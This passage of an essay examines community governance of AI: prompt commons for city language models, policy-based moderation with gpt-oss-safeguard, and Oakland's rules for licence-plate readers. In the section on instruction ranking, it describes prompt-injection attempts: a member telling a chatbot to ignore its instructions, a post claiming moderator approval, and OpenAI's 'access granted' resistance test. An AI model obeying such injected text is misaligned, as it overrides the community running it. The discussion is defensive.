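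Under the veto-enabled regime, the prompt goes into quarantine and the city stops using it. According to *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026), the organisation's veto blocks the prompt until a review with a deadline ends in a recorded decision to accept, modify or reject. The reviewers might keep the prompt but add that seating must remain near public transport. Either side could then appeal, and the 2025 version sets a 72-hour target for appeals.

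The minority veto is therefore weaker than its name suggests, because the reviewers can put the prompt back unchanged after a delay and a public explanation. Mushkani doesn't say who the reviewers are or who hears the appeal. If the maintainers who accepted the prompt do both jobs, the seniors will have little protection, as blocked editors on Croatian Wikipedia found. The veto also depends on someone seeing the recommendation. If the planner had used it in an internal memo, the seniors would not have known about it until the benches were removed.

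### Where the prompts came from

Participants recruited through Montréal community organisations wrote 443 prompts. Software then removed duplicates, paraphrased prompts and invented further scenarios, bringing the total to 3,317. Software therefore wrote about seven in eight of the final prompts. The word "Indigenous" appeared in none of the participants' prompts but in 1.4 percent of the expanded set. Some participants may have used another term, such as First Nations, but a count of the expanded set would still suggest a contribution that participants had not made. For the same reason, paraphrases should not count towards a quota.

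The prompts were also an odd choice for testing policy advice. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 24 people wrote 440 prompts for an image generator, and GPT-4o added about 2,910 more. The numbers are so close that these are probably mostly the same prompts. One prompt from that project asks for a quiet, inclusive meditation garden in a busy urban area. An image generator can use that, but it gives a language model very little help in deciding between parking spaces and a cycle lane.

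### What the pilot found

The test gave one language model 50 short descriptions of disputes over streets and public spaces. For each dispute, the model had to choose one of two opposing positions or a neutral or compromise answer. In 2025, Mushkani called the two positions left-leaning and right-leaning. The 2026 version reports the same percentages but calls the positions priority for vehicles and priority for walking, cycling, transit and access.

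With a strongly opinionated prompt by one author, 12 of 50 answers (24 percent) were neutral. With prompts from the open, curated and veto-enabled collections, 24 to 26 answers (48 to 52 percent) were neutral. A fifth method, which gave the model six prompts from different groups and told it to deliberate and propose a compromise, produced 51 percent neutral answers.

The increase from 12 to 24 is unlikely to be due to the particular disputes tested, but it is doubtful that shared governance caused it. In the open regime, the model received one randomly chosen prompt at a time, so each answer still depended on a single contribution. The baseline differed mainly in that its author had deliberately taken a strong position. A planner's ordinary prompt, written alone and never reviewed, might also have given 50 percent. A fairer baseline would have used several dozen such prompts.

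The quotas and the veto made no visible difference to neutrality either, since the open collection did about as well without them. Vague prompts could explain the whole pattern. Mushkani and colleagues found that people comparing generated images were more often undecided when GPT-4o had written the prompt, possibly because its prompts were less specific. That neutrality was in people's ratings rather than in a model's advice, but a vague prompt could plausibly have a similar effect on both.

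The baseline's 38 decisive answers split evenly, with 19 for each side. The opinionated prompt led the model to choose a side more often, but not consistently the same side. That also doesn't fit the worry that one person's values will become the city's default.

A neutral answer is also not necessarily a better one. The benchmark counted postponing a decision as a compromise, so a model that recommended further study of every dangerous crossing would have scored 100 percent. If a disability group wants a ramp and a shopkeeper wants the space for a display, building half a ramp would help neither of them. Mushkani accepts much of this in the later version, treating the neutral share as a description of the answers rather than a goal, and concedes that compromise can favour the status quo and hide who bears the cost. It would have been more useful to measure whether residents thought the right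 considerations had decided each case.

### Satisfaction and repair times

Twelve people rated how acceptable the answers were for their own group on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which method had produced them. Two raters came from each of six groups: seniors, women, ethnic minorities, disabled people, LGBTQ+ people and religious minorities. The average rating was 4.35 for the single author, 4.92 for the curated collection and 5.48 for the veto-enabled one.

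Satisfaction rose by more than half a point while the neutral share hardly changed, which is the best evidence in the pilot that the veto had an effect. The evidence is still thin, because with two raters in a group, one person who is a point more generous raises the group's average by half a point. Mushkani also doesn't report how many prompts the organisations vetoed.

The standard deviation of the six group averages, a measure of how far apart they were, fell from 0.86 with the single author to 0.44 with curation, then rose to 0.66 with the veto. The veto seems to have pleased some groups much more than others. That might be fair if those groups had the most to object to, or it might mean that some organisations used their veto more effectively.

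The pilot's most impressive numbers, the times taken to deal with harmful answers, came from a simulation. The average was 30.5 hours in the open regime, 11.8 in the curated one and 5.6 with the veto. According to an appendix to the 2025 paper, the 50 incidents for each regime were synthetic, and the repair times were drawn at random from distributions with averages of 36, 12 and 6 hours. Mushkani chose those averages beforehand, so the ranking of the regimes reflects those choices and not any actual repairs.

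Mushkani now calls this part a stress test of the workflow, not an estimate of how institutions respond, but still presents the times as an illustration that procedures can speed up a response. The times can't show this, because the speed was an assumption. A real veto might well be slower, since someone has to convene reviewers and hear an appeal. Quarantine would at least stop further use of the prompt in the meantime. A pilot with real organisations could time the quarantine and the final decision separately.

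### Who speaks for a group

Quotas guard against a problem with Wikipedia's open discussions, where the people who turn up decide. If a release contains 60 prompts and each of six groups must supply at least five, the most active group can't fill more than 35 places. But somebody has to draw up the list of groups, and the quotas do nothing for people whose group isn't on it, such as street vendors or teenagers. Many people also belong to several groups. A single prompt from a disabled woman of 75 could count toward three quotas, which may describe her accurately but leaves less room for anyone else.

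The veto makes the same difficulty worse because it belongs to organisations. Two seniors' groups might disagree about the benches if one has had complaints about drinking in the square. Whichever group holds the veto then speaks for all the city's older residents. Mushkani refers to "representative organisations" but doesn't explain how an organisation gains or loses that status. For the image project, the researchers contacted 100 organisations and worked with 30. That is a reasonable way to find workshop participants, but a group without paid staff may never answer the email, and under this system it would have no veto.

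Adding more organisations could also overload the reviewers. If 30 organisations each independently objected to 3 percent of prompts, only 40 percent of prompts would avoid a veto (0.97 to the power of 30), and the reviewers would have to examine about 265 of the 443. In practice, objections would overlap and the number would be lower, but a small team of volunteers could still fall weeks behind. Requiring two organisations to agree on a veto would reduce the load, but a group with no allies would then be unable to veto a prompt.

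*The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis (Mushkani, 2026), relies less on organisations. It proposes standing panels of 12 to 18 residents, most of them chosen to reflect the city's population, with a few extra seats for interested groups. Members would receive pay, childcare and translation, and the panel could recommend that the city pause an AI system. Mushkani warns against treating any member as a stable representative of a group, and acknowledges that panels can tire or fall under the influence of organised interests. No city has yet taken the scheme through a full cycle of buying, using, correcting and retiring a system.

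A small community could avoid some of this by giving the veto to any group of a set size. The tenants' association might let any ten subtenants suspend a chatbot instruction for two weeks, so it wouldn't have to decide who represents subtenants in general.

### The eight principles as procedures

The 2025 proposal assigns a procedure to each principle:

| Ostrom's principle | Procedure in Prompt Commons |
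|---|---|
| Boundaries | Defined places and groups; contributors declare their affiliation |
| Fit with local conditions | Prompts name a place, and those tied to local policy get priority |
| Users change the rules | Public proposals and votes on the quotas and the checklist |
| Monitoring | A public log, with a link from each prompt to its discussion |
| Graduated sanctions | Minor corrections first, then up to temporary suspension |
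| Settling disputes | Fast appeals, with a target of 72 hours |
| Recognition by authorities | The city accepts the collection as an advisory asset |
| Nested governance | Neighbourhood collections that feed a citywide one |

The pilot compared ways of selecting prompts, so it offers no evidence on the votes, appeals or suspensions, and the graduated sanctions remain a proposal. The sanctions also apply only to contributors, though a city department that uses a quarantined prompt anyway could be the more serious offender. Because the collection is "advisory", it could not stop the department. The thesis goes further, proposing that the city's contracts include a power to pause or end the use of a system.

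The second principle leaves out half of Ostrom's version, which also links what people take to what they contribute. Under the default licence, Creative Commons Attribution, a company could build a commercial planning tool from the residents' prompts and would only have to credit them. Communities can choose a version of the licence that requires adaptations to stay under the same terms, but this doesn't get them paid either.

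Contributors have one way to put pressure on the city, which Mushkani calls a "prompt strike". Those who object to how the city uses their prompts withdraw them for a while, and the drop in the tool's performance is meant to make the city take notice. Wikipedia's editors have this kind of power because the encyclopedia needs their daily work, but a prompt keeps working without its author. The city could keep a copy, since nobody can revoke a Creative Commons licence for material that others already hold, and Mushkani notes that copies may survive a withdrawal. The pilot's results also suggest that a strike would be hard to notice, because a random prompt from the open collection gave about the same share of neutral answers as a carefully chosen one. If disabled authors withdrew their prompts on step-free routes, other disabled residents would be the first to suffer.

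### A workshop for researchers

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) briefly describes another use of the eight principles, as the plan for a university workshop on using language models in research. Participants set boundaries by deciding what help from AI is acceptable at each phase of a project. They check one another's citations and data sources. Someone who breaks the rules first gets a mild correction and may eventually have to disclose how they used AI.

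The workshop governs how researchers use the model and doesn't change the model itself, so its sanctions can apply to people who care about them. A doctoral student whose chatbot invented a reference would probably rather hear about it from a colleague than from a journal. Participants also have a reason to check each other's citations carefully, since the colleague they check will soon be checking theirs. Harré says that this reduces the effort of policing and builds trust, but reports no outcomes, such as how many false citations the participants caught or whether they kept checking after the workshop ended. A department could measure the effect with little effort by sampling the references in its draft papers before the workshop and again six months later.

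## Giving a community's written policy to a moderation model

The researchers in Harré's workshop can check each other's citations by hand because there are few of them. An online group with thousands of posts a month may want software to find the ones that break its rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges text against a written policy the user supplies. A community can therefore apply its own policy without training a model, but it still has to check how reliably gpt-oss-safeguard follows that policy.

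### From policy to verdict

Suppose the tenants' association opens a message board and adopts a rule that members may not reveal another household's debts or illnesses, though they may write about their own. Somebody posts that flat 12 owes three months' rent. The association's software sends the model the policy and the post. The model first generates its reasoning, which might be that the post concerns someone else's debt, so the exception doesn't apply. It then outputs its conclusion that the post breaks the rule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the customer decides what to do with that conclusion. The association could hide the post, send the member a reminder or pass the post to a volunteer.

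A traditional moderation classifier learns from thousands of posts that its makers have labeled acceptable or unacceptable, and it never receives the written policy. If the rule changes, someone has to relabel the posts and train the classifier again. A tenants' association would not have thousands of posts about rent arrears, so it could not build such a classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy along with each post, so the association's committee can change a sentence in the evening and use the new rule the next morning.

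The model's reasoning can help a volunteer find which part of the policy led to a mistake. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy the model received. A secretary who forwards it to a member as the official explanation could quote a rule the association never adopted.

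### What OpenAI measured

In its main test, OpenAI gave the larger and smaller versions of the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger version was correct 46.3 percent of the time and the smaller one 43.6 percent. The general model that OpenAI trained further to make the larger version scored 32.5 percent, so the extra training helped.

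OpenAI also used two public collections of posts and chatbot queries, on which the larger version had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 percent. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged posts that really break a rule, with recall (*R*), the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

A model with 75 percent precision and 93 percent recall has an F1 score of about 83 percent, and so does a model with the two numbers reversed. Members would notice the difference, because a quarter of the first model's flags would be wrong, compared with only 7 percent of the second's. A community should therefore ask for both precision and recall.

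Both tests used OpenAI's own policies or adaptations of them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the model applies rules that a community writes for itself, and applying such rules is its main attraction. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the model, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on every post. For its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content needs the slower check.

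### Exceptions and unusual rules

Independent researchers have since tested models on harder policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations between people and chatbots with three policies. The first has about 16 separate rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third expresses similar rules through invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table shows how often each model named exactly the rules that a conversation broke.

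| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| The same model, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 94 percent of the time would get all 16 right in only about 37 percent of conversations if its mistakes on different rules were independent. The drop to 2 percent is more serious because real policies have exceptions, as even the tenants' short rule does. Checking one rule at a time restored most of the lost accuracy, but the researchers had gathered the relevant parts of the policy for each rule beforehand. This method also required running the model nearly 30 times per conversation.

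The models often reacted to a phrase regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it. On the tenants' board, this could mean flagging a member who quotes an insult to complain about it. Language models wrote the benchmark's conversations and policies, and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels a little over 90 percent of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. Still, the results favour a short policy, with each exception next to the rule it modifies.

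A model may also fall back on what it learned in training. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges, including the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. They wrote two variants of an ordinary safety policy, one that allowed any mention of self-harm but prohibited any mention of sex, and one that prohibited even neutral information on sensitive subjects. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but on average the judges changed about 5 percent. The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the ordinary one.

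This could be a problem for a support group whose members need to talk frankly about self-harm. The group could try a remedy from the same study and ask the model to sort posts into classes 1 and 2 instead of safe and unsafe. With these neutral labels, the judges responded to the rewritten policies more than twice as strongly. The figures are averages, so gpt-oss-safeguard may have done better or worse.

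Newer models offer similar freedom. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with more than 80 built-in types of risk, which users can narrow, expand or replace with their own rules. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports F1 scores for another model under several custom policies, ranging from 0.72 for a game to 1.00 for a language-learning service. Turning on the model's reasoning raised the game score to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film policy from 0.86 to 0.73. A community therefore can't tell from a published average which setting will suit its own rules.

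A community can also start from somebody else's rules. OpenAI released ready-written policies for gpt-oss-safeguard with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). These would save volunteers some drafting, though they could be as generic as the rules Meta AI suggested to WhatsApp administrators.

### Whose instructions come first

AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source. The company's rules come first, then those of the organisation that deploys the model, then the user's. OpenAI calls the deploying organisation a "developer", even if, like the tenants' association, it has only typed a paragraph into a website. If a member tells the association's chatbot to ignore the association's instructions about rent strikes, the model should still follow them.

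OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a fairly small number are hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, such as those against helping to make a bomb. Many others are defaults. For example, a default discourages abuse, but a user who asks for a mocking speech about themselves can normally have one. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says it aims to let people customise the tool as far as is safe and feasible. The association can therefore set the chatbot's tone, restrict it to housing questions and forbid it to recommend rent strikes, but it cannot remove a hard rule, even by unanimous vote.

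Anthropic's constitution for Claude also takes priority over a customer's instructions. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's Model Spec and notes that company employees wrote most of both, with some outside consultation. No independent body settles disputes about what the documents mean. The Model Spec allows some white lies, while Claude's constitution forbids almost all of them, so a drawing club that wants its bot to praise every beginner's work might find an OpenAI model more likely to comply. A community that chooses a model also accepts rules it had no part in writing and can change only by switching suppliers.

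These limits matter most for chatbots. A moderation model only has to label posts, so a community can ask it to prohibit almost anything without conflicting with a hard rule. The resistance that Alloula and colleagues found is harder to deal with because no document lists it.

The ranking still matters for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI trained it to prioritize a "system" message over a "developer" message, and both over a "user" message. A community that runs the model itself can write the system and developer messages. If it rents the model from a hosting firm, the firm can put its own instructions in the system message.

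The post under review normally goes in the lowest position so that its author can't give the model orders, but this protection is imperfect. Somebody might add a line to an insult claiming that the moderators have already approved it. In one test, OpenAI checked whether user messages could make the model print "access granted" against its system instructions. The larger version resisted 73 percent of the time and the smaller one 51 percent. These were chat tests rather than moderation tests, but a community should include a few such tricks when it tests its policy.

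### When the supplier replaces the model

If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may interpret a community's policy differently, even if the community tested the policy on the old one. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models the same policy from the social network Bluesky. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, agreed on most posts, but Qwen labelled some posts acceptable that Gemma labelled rude. When asked for reasons, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it.

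Two of the researchers then judged these disagreements and often reached different conclusions, so neither model was plainly wrong. But a community that switched from Qwen to Gemma would become stricter about rudeness without anyone voting for it. In the terms of Ostrom's school, the supplier would have changed an operational rule without going through the collective-choice rule.

A saved set of test cases can reveal such a change. Botender reruns its saved cases when members edit a task, and the tenants could do the same whenever the model changes. Suppose they keep 200 real posts, with names removed, and the committee's decision on each. The old model's verdicts match 180 of the decisions, and the new model's match 184. That gain of four could combine 14 corrected mistakes with 10 new ones. If all 10 new mistakes involve posts about illness, the committee will want to rewrite the policy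 before using the new model, so it should read the changed verdicts as well as compare the totals.

The set also has to be fairly large. If the new model misjudges one in 50 posts about illness, it has a 36 percent chance of judging all 50 such test cases correctly (0.98 to the power of 50). Volunteers can improve the set by adding every mistake that members report.

Test cases show a community what has changed. With an open-weight model, the community can also refuse the change, because it can keep its own copy and use it for as long as it likes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* gives instructions for running the model on one's own computer. To do this, the community has to pay for a powerful enough machine and find someone to maintain it.

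A frozen model also won't learn new slang. Alloula and colleagues tested judges on prompts containing words or events from after July 2024, which many of the judges had not been trained on. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Members could keep a glossary of local expressions in the policy to explain in-jokes that no model has learned.

### Why most flags can be wrong

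Even an accurate moderation model can flag more posts that follow the rules than posts that break them. Suppose an online group's members write 10,000 posts in a month, 100 of them break a rule, and the model classifies both kinds of post correctly 95 percent of the time. It would flag about 95 posts that break the rule and 495 that don't.

| | Breaks a rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
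| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged posts, about 16 percent, are real breaches. The model rarely flags an acceptable post, but acceptable posts outnumber breaches 99 to 1, so most of its flags are wrong. Catching all 100 breaches would raise the share of correct flags only to 17 percent. If the model correctly passed 99 percent of acceptable posts, roughly half of its flags would be correct.

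Results on real posts are similar. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged that 2.7 percent broke the network's policy. They gave four leading models the full policy, and 31 to 55 percent of the posts flagged were actual breaches, depending on the model. These figures imply that the models wrongly flagged only about 1.5 to 3.6 percent of acceptable posts. The models also missed at least a third of the breaches. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but caught just 12 percent of the breaches. All of these figures are rough because the sample contained only 27 breaches. The study did not test gpt-oss-safeguard.

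In this test, models that received only the names and definitions of the prohibited categories flagged far too much. Adding detailed rules and exceptions cut the flags roughly in half. When examples of past decisions replaced the detailed rules, the best models did about as well, but processing the examples made one of them more than six times slower. A community with limited computing power would probably do better to write out its exceptions.

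Because only 16 percent of flags are correct, the first response should be a reminder, not an automatic suspension. A reminder may also be enough for many real offenders, because even a small penalty can meet the deterrence condition when a model catches 95 percent of breaches.

Under graduated sanctions, only breaches that a person has confirmed should count towards a heavier penalty. If the system counted flags as offences, someone who wrote 100 acceptable posts in a month could expect five false flags and would have about an 88 percent chance of at least three. The most active members would move up the scale fastest. This calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are random, but a member whose dialect the model often misclassifies could receive even more false flags.

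Appeals to a human would correct some mistakes, but many people won't appeal. If one in five of the 495 wrongly flagged authors did, 396 mistakes would remain. A safer approach would be to have a volunteer check every flag before the community does anything more serious than send a reminder. At a minute per post, this would take about ten hours a month, compared with 167 hours to read all 10,000 posts.

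Reddit's volunteer moderators already correct many automated decisions. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disagreed about roughly one case in seven. In 93 percent of disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed a comment and a human immediately restored it. One filter removed a comment for containing "entrenched", because the letters "tren" were on a list meant to catch posts on transgender topics.

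These decisions date from before ChatGPT, and a language model would be less likely to make that mistake. But language models had trouble with comments that human moderators had disagreed about. The best one scored 0.51 on these, close to guessing, and 0.61 on comments the moderators had agreed about. Most of the communities were political or controversial, so a gardening group might have fewer disputes.

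### What moderators learn from moderating

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that communities should let models do much less of this work, because volunteers lose expertise when a model applies the rules for them. Deciding cases and arguing over the hard ones teaches moderators what members mean by their words, and they use that knowledge when they next revise the rules. If a model takes over the cases, the volunteers will know less about how the rules work in practice, and their revisions will probably get worse.

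Moderators may keep rewording rules that the model misinterprets until the community has the rules that the software can handle. Some may keep the prompt secret so that nobody can learn to evade it, but then members can't see which rules apply to them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI should only assist human decisions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for its mistakes.

This position paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how much moderators forget or whether their rules get worse. But the mechanism is plausible. Wikipedia's editors wrote their guideline on language models after years of finding false references themselves, and people who had only read a weekly total of removed pages would have found that guideline harder to write.

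One objection is that volunteers already have too much to do. Wikipedia's administrators described themselves as overwhelmed, and Alipour and colleagues cite research on burnout among volunteer moderators. A moderator who quits takes all of that knowledge with them. Much of the work, such as repeatedly deleting advertisements, also teaches moderators very little about their community.

The reply is strongest for spam and weakest for disputed cases, which are also the ones models handle badly. A community could therefore let a model remove obvious advertisements and have people decide on the other flagged posts. Volunteers could make their own decision before seeing the model's, so that they don't get used to agreeing with it.

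They would still see an unrepresentative selection of posts, because the model would have chosen them. Reading a random sample of the unflagged posts would give them a better idea of ordinary conversation, but it would rarely turn up a missed breach. In the example above, only five of the 9,410 unflagged posts broke a rule, so a sample of 200 would usually contain none. Reports from members are a better way to find missed breaches.

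The people who amend the policy also need to see some of these cases. In Valencia, the syndic had to own and farm land that the canal served, so he lived under the rules he enforced. The tenants could ask every committee member who votes on the policy to review flagged posts for an hour a month.

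## Oakland and other cities that regulate surveillance tools

An online group that writes a moderation policy depends mostly on goodwill to make it work, but a city council can pass rules that legally bind its own departments. Oakland, California, has had such rules for surveillance tools since 2018. Their hardest test has been a network of 290 licence-plate readers from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company.

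A plate reader is a camera, usually on a light pole, with software that reads the number plate of every passing car. The software compares each plate with "hot lists" of vehicles that police are looking for, and alerts officers when it finds a match. It also stores the plate, time and place (for 30 days in Oakland) so officers can look up where a car has been. Police elsewhere can search Oakland's records if its department gives them access. Drivers can't opt out, and CIP thought collective rules were most worthwhile for tools like that.

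### From use policy to annual report

Oakland's system grew out of an advisory committee that was working on a policy for a city surveillance centre. According to a City of Oakland staff report, the committee drafted another policy, for infrared cameras, in only two meetings, and the council adopted it in October 2015. Staff took this as a sign that a standing group could write such rules quickly, and a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission followed.

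The council adopted City of Oakland's *Surveillance and Community Safety Ordinance* (2018) in May of that year. A department that wants a new surveillance tool now goes through these steps:

1. The department writes an impact report and a use policy. The policy covers who may use the tool and why, how long the city keeps the data, and who else may see it.
2. The commission, a volunteer board, reviews both documents at a public meeting and makes a recommendation.
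3. The council votes in public. It must first consider the recommendation and decide whether the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.
4. Every year, the department reports on how it used the tool, who received data, complaints, audits, costs and results. The commission then advises the council to continue, stop or change the policy.
5. If a department breaks the ordinance or its own use policy, residents can sue. Employees responsible for a breach can face retraining, suspension or dismissal.

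Departments need approval even to accept a grant for new equipment, according to *Surveillance Ordinance* (DeVries, 2017). They have to explain the tool before they use it, as the operator of a Wikipedia bot does.

The police therefore draft the operational rules for their own tool, and the council holds the collective-choice power. The commission can only advise. Two of its nine seats were vacant in November 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025). When it reviewed the plate readers in June 2026, five commissioners attended, the minimum for a valid meeting, so one more absence could have postponed the review.

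Commissioners have also tried to change the ordinance itself. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2020) discussed amendments to ban predictive policing and remote biometric surveillance. In April 2026 it dealt with a proposed change of supplier, a problem any community can face. The police wanted to replace CrimeTracer, a search tool for police records, with another company's product. Commissioners removed this request from the annual report and recommended that any new supplier be required to follow the existing use policy.

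### The vote on Flock

In autumn 2025 the police proposed a two-year agreement with Flock for up to $2,252,500. It covered the 290 plate readers, 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom, and software for adding footage from privately owned cameras. The police also wanted the council to waive competitive bidding, according to the City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement*.

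Piedmont Exedra reports that the commission voted 4 to 2 against the proposal in October because of privacy concerns. On 18 November the council's Public Safety Committee split 2 to 2. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reports that more than 100 people had signed up to speak at that meeting, most of them opposed. A different committee then sent the proposal straight to the full council, although many people had expected an amended version to return to the Public Safety Committee. The council approved it 7 to 1 in December after hearing from 145 members of the public.

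Councilmember Rowena Brown had voted against the proposal in committee. Before the final vote, Brown and Charlene Wang, who supported the proposal, added stronger limits on out-of-state sharing and a plan for five independent audits during the two-year contract. The opponents lost, but they probably helped produce these conditions.

The city then didn't sign the contract. A council vote only authorises the city administrator to sign. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the reporter behind the Oakland Observer said police had confirmed in August 2026 that the contract was unsigned. Nobody has publicly explained the delay, though the reporter mentions speculation that the city is waiting for the result of a lawsuit.

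As a result, the 40 extra cameras and the private footage were on hold, but the existing readers kept running. The reporter guesses that the readers operate under an agreement with the California Highway Patrol. The police department's annual report instead cites a three-year agreement with Flock that the council authorised in October 2023. Under either arrangement, the two-year period for the independent audits had not begun by August.

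A contractual penalty for unauthorised sharing would give a city a step between complaining and leaving, but Oakland can't enforce new terms in a contract it hasn't signed.

### Arrests, alerts and a flattering audit

The police published their figures for 2025 in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The cameras recorded 638.7 million plate reads, or about 6,000 per camera per day, and generated 1.1 million alerts. Officers could not keep up, so the department left alerts for stolen cars and stolen plates switched off.

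It credited the system with 51 recovered guns and 162 arrests, including 22 for carjacking and 19 for murder or manslaughter. At roughly $900,000 a year, the cameras cost less than $6,000 per arrest, which many residents would consider good value if the suspects would otherwise have gone free. The report can't show how many would have gone free without the cameras. It also lists 174 recovered vehicles in one place, but a table elsewhere adds up to 25.

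Supporters also point out that Oakland had 509 police officers when a study recommended 877, so a tool that saves detectives' time is more valuable there than in a well-staffed city. Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told the council that the cameras also deter crime and pointed to falling numbers of homicides and carjackings. But homicides were falling in many American cities at the time, so a decline in Oakland is weak evidence for deterrence. Flock Safety's own account, *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025), describes support from Chinatown business owners and the Oakland branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, which shows that the demand for cameras doesn't come only from the police.

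Richmond, a few miles north, asked for better evidence. Umanzor (2026), in *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*, reports that councillors delayed approving a new system while staff compiled data on the Flock cameras. Richmond had temporarily shut down the cameras in late 2025, so staff could compare how many similar cases police solved with and without them. A few months of data from one city would leave much uncertainty but would be more informative than a list of successful cases.

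The Oakland police also audited their own searches. They took a random sample of 500, dropped four that the software had generated, and checked the other 496. All of them included a type of crime, and 98 percent included a report or incident number. However, officers now have to fill in these fields before the software will run a search. The audit checked whether officers had given a reason, not whether the reason was true.

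The department said it was not aware of any violations or potential violations of its policy. But a coalition letter from the ACLU of Northern California (2025) had cited logs as evidence that California police shared Oakland's plate data with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Secure Justice, a local privacy group, had sued over sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies. The police replied in ABC7 News' *SF and Oakland police illegally shared license plate data with federal agencies* that they share data only with California agencies, which are subject to state limits on immigration enforcement. The department may not have counted misuse by one of those agencies as its own violation, but residents whose cars appear in the data would probably want to know about such misuse.

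On 4 June 2026 the commission voted 5 to 0 to accept the report and advised the council that the benefits outweighed the costs. It also supported a revised use policy, which requires annual audits of searches by outside agencies. Both the city's chief privacy officer and a police official would have to approve new sharing arrangements. The revision also widens police use of plate data to cover illegal dumping.

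Thirteen days later, San Francisco's police chief disclosed improper searches there. The searches had come through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), which shares information among police agencies and had been on Oakland's own access list in 2024. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission was due to hear allegations that NCRIC had obtained Flock data illegally, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 2 July.

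### How other cities found outside searches

San Francisco's police discovered the searches during a routine audit in May 2026. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports 299 searches over about a year. California law bars police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but NCRIC is a Californian body and had the city's permission to search. California Insider's *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* reports that NCRIC had given night-time access to analysts from another organisation, the Western States Information Network, who ran the searches.

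The 299 searches made up 0.005 percent of the total, which implies about six million searches in a year. A random sample of 500, like Oakland's, would have had only a 2.5 percent chance of including even one of them:

*1 − (1 − 0.00005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025*

Auditors would have to check about 60,000 searches to have a 95 percent chance of finding a rare abuse. Random samples are good for estimating how often officers leave a box empty, but to find rare abuses, auditors need to run a targeted search of the whole log.

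Berkeley's police found searches whose stated reasons contained the abbreviations of federal agencies. According to a City of Berkeley (2025) report on surveillance technology, 99.81 percent of outside searches had a permitted reason. At San Francisco's search volume, the remaining 0.19 percent would be more than 11,000 searches a year. According to a memo in the City of Berkeley (2025) police board's papers, one outside agency had searched for the purpose of federal immigration enforcement. The memo also criticises the police for reporting only complaints made to their own internal affairs unit and leaving out those made to the civilian oversight office. Officers who know that the police check for abbreviations can also avoid detection by typing "investigation" instead.

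Sometimes the logs are inadequate. The Almanac reports that outside agencies searched Redwood City's network although the city's police had told Flock to allow only California agencies. Neither the police nor Flock could tell whether the searches had returned images from the city's cameras. Flock acknowledged that some California networks had been "inadvertently accessible" to agencies in other states, and said its earlier logs were too limited to settle some cases.

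Mountain View had the most serious problem with the supplier. Its police discovered that Flock had switched on a nationwide setting that gave federal agencies access. A City of Berkeley (2026) document reports that 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras had also been open to statewide searches since installation. More than 250 Californian agencies had run about 600,000 unauthorised searches in just over a year. All of this could have happened even if Mountain View's own officers had followed every rule.

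### Sanctions that reach the supplier

The cities responded in very different ways:

| City | Response | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2025 | Ordered its police to stop sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies | Its own officers |
| Berkeley, 2025 | Narrowed sharing and switched off statewide searches | Outside agencies |
| San Francisco, 2026 | Cut off one agency and began a review | NCRIC |
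| Mountain View, 2026 | Switched off the cameras, then ended the contract | Flock |
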